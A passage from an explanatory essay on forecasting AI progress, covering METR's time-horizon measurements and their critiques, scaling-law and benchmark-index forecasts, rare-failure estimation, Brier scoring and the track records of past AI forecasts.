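On these numbers, Goldberg's figure is close to a cautious upper estimate. The question for the next few years is whether anyone will pay for the thousand years of data in the third row. That is 8.8 million hours, so if each robot needs a human operator at $20 an hour, wages alone would come to about $175 million, which a large company could afford. Readers who think the median should be 50 years or 50,000 can substitute that value and see how the estimates change.

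The forecast also determines in advance how its probabilities should change after a failed test. If a developer collects 100 years of suitable data and fails the test, the chance of success by 1,000 years of data falls from 44% to 29%, and the chance that the method can never work rises to about 13%. If a robot passes after learning mostly in simulation, the forecast's condition about the method has not been met. The result is then no evidence of how many years of real recordings the original method needed, and the forecaster has to write a new distribution.

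## Forecasting from measured performance and keeping score

A forecaster can also leave data and compute out of the calculation and extend the record of what AI systems have been able to do. METR's time horizon is the best-known record of this kind. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in four steps:

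1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate it.
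3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results: chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β). Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, because the chance is exactly 50% when t equals h.
4. They plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

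GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

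### A faster trend and a test that ran out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the change in the lower rows came from the choice of tasks. The horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which steepened the line between them. The top row hardly changed because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

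Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, the three revised trends imply horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR measured about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three forecasts fall inside that interval, so the result doesn't show which trend was right.

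The interval was so wide because few tasks in the test were still hard for the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had timed just five of those. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR published a new version with more open-ended and much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

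### How far to trust a horizon

METR's critics have focused on its small number of tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range. METR largely agrees. In a reply to critics, METR (2026) gave the original interval for Opus 4.5's horizon, from under two hours to over 20, and one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

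METR argues that its trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon and move the line up without changing its slope. Two outside checks support this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a different benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's recent trend, but gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

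The statistical model also has some odd effects. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR (2026) replaced its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% for longer tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR considers this a smaller problem than the choice of tasks, which often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

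Equal steps on the graph also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include some easy doublings.

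### From tests to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and the people who timed them are a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. Horizons also vary by orders of magnitude between fields. They are about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

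In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger case with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He converted models' scores on a general capability index into time horizons, then compared these with the same models' performance on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes.

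The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure. Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is measured. When METR tried its method on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If the companies' figures are based on the working time of employees who know the code, this could explain a factor of 5 to 18 of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of roughly two to seven. A trend in time horizons is therefore decent evidence about when models will complete well-specified tasks of a given length, but it is probably a poor basis for planning a company's staffing.

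The November tests support the same conclusion. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. By METR's curve, the length of task that a model completes with probability p is

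h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simpler pattern, in which a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. For a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50%, the two curves give:

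| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

Nobody has enough data to choose between the bottom two figures. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, because a test with 2% broken tasks would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

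A forecast that leaves out the success rate can be wrong by years. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. On that assumption, Ord calculates that it will take about 14 months for models to do at 80% what they now do at 50%. By METR's curve, getting from 50% to 99% takes nearly eight doublings, or more than four years at the original pace and almost three years at the pace since 2023.

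### Pooling many models

Other forecasters combine results from many models and tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing public models. Three underlying abilities explained most of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Within a family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from these abilities.

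Researchers fitted curves to the results of weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. The predictions were close, but the stronger models had already been tested, so this was easier than forecasting the performance of a model nobody has built.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to predict, early in 2025, that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was a little too high, but far closer than most of the data-volume thresholds.

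A developer that controls the training can forecast even more accurately. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its success rate on groups of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the score itself and so avoids some of the apparent jumps in benchmark scores.

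Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale. It uses the same kind of curve as the time horizon, but works out how hard each benchmark is from the models' scores instead of from human times:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI can add harder tests to the index as models master the old ones, so models take longer to reach the top of it than they do on a single benchmark. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting one older Claude model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

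Forecasting from the index requires extending its trend, and the trend has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). A straight line drawn in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the gain that followed. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may not extend to the whole field, since Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a break in early 2026.

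### Rare failures

An average score gives little information about a failure that happens once in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate such failures from a small test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful one even if it never does so in testing. The team recorded how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, then extended the pattern using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

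Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had started with. The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Someone looking for a weakness breaks that assumption, as the attackers who beat KataGo did.

A car has no equivalent list of probabilities for crashes it avoided, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from milder and more common failures. By Waymo's analysis, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that rate holds, there should be about 20 in the next 30 million miles, with a 95% range of 12 to 29. Waymo drives that far in about two months, so a wrong forecast can be exposed quickly. Forecasts of fatal crashes take much longer to test. Two in 271 million miles imply 0.2 in the next 30 million, so having none over that distance would prove almost nothing.

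Each road type and kind of weather needs its own rate. Otherwise a company's expansion onto motorways will look like a change in its software. The rate of new kinds of failure gives a separate check. In the earlier example, the next unusual event had a 3% chance of being a new kind, so the next 1,000 events should include about 30 new kinds. If 60 turn up, the cars have entered unfamiliar conditions or the engineers have started sorting events more finely. Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to publish such counts, although their engineers could easily make them.

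### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts for the end of a year:

| Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
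|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes half of a set of 20-hour tasks | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A regulator approves a driverless car nationwide | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| A robot passes a household test | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average, 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound confident or 50% to sound cautious.

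It takes many questions to tell skill from luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, there is still about a 12% chance that six or fewer will happen. AI milestones are not independent, since one unexpected advance can bring several of them forward at once, so a poor score on ten questions about AI may reflect a single mistake.

### Track records

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict four benchmark results for June 2022.

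| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to reach about 52% in 2025, so progress was three years ahead of their forecast. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

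The machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 made similar errors. Their median forecast for when a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, was around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers expected machines to write a good school history essay by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, and no robot could do that by then.

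In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, which gives Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. A strong record in politics or economics evidently didn't carry over to AI. The institute has since set up a panel of experts who answer new questions regularly, but many of its first questions are about 2027 and 2030, so its record will take time to build.

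People who expected very fast progress made the opposite error in 2025, overestimating how much systems would improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that the best system would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The actual figure was 75%, according to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jumps he had thought possible.

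In 2026 forecasters went back to their usual error of underestimating progress. On 14 January Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. By early March the best model was already at about 12 hours, one doubling short of her median with almost ten months left. In November the *AI 2027* team estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount their scenario did not reach until five months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. As recently as August, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.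 The new forecasts rely heavily on METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, so they could move again when more of the evidence is public.

Most of these forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and language. The exceptions were forecasts about robots and deliberately altered images, and forecasts by people who had already assumed a sharp acceleration. Moving every AI forecast earlier to correct for this would be a mistake.

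### A checklist for a usable forecast

- **Milestone and judge.** Name the test, the pass mark, the success rate and who decides. Include a rule for what happens if the test runs out. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market, has such a rule, which allows METR to replace its tasks with a comparable set.
- **Method.** State which kind of system the forecast is about, and whether simulation, extra reasoning time or training on another model's output counts.
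- **Distribution.** Give a median and a range, including for growth rates, and a probability that the milestone never arrives by this method.
- **Evidence that would change it.** Write down in advance what result would move the forecast, and by how much.
- **Scoring date.** Choose a date within a year or two for at least part of the forecast, and publish the score.

There is a strong case for stating the method a forecast assumes, because changes of method in speech, Go and language models altered the data or compute requirement by factors ranging from a few to several hundred. Nobody has shown that stating the method makes forecasters more accurate, but it does help readers see when a number is out of date.

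Experiments in geopolitical forecasting also support giving probabilities and revising them. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that people who made frequent, small revisions to their forecasts were more accurate than those who made occasional large ones. Most of the questions resolved within a year, so the results may not apply to AI forecasts that look ten years ahead.

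The other items are only sensible practice. A precise milestone makes scoring possible, but the MMLU threshold was precise and still wrong. No study appears to have tested whether setting a revision rule in advance works better than revising as news arrives. The scoring date has the least direct evidence behind it, but it is probably the item to keep if a forecaster keeps only one, because without it nobody would find out whether the others had helped.
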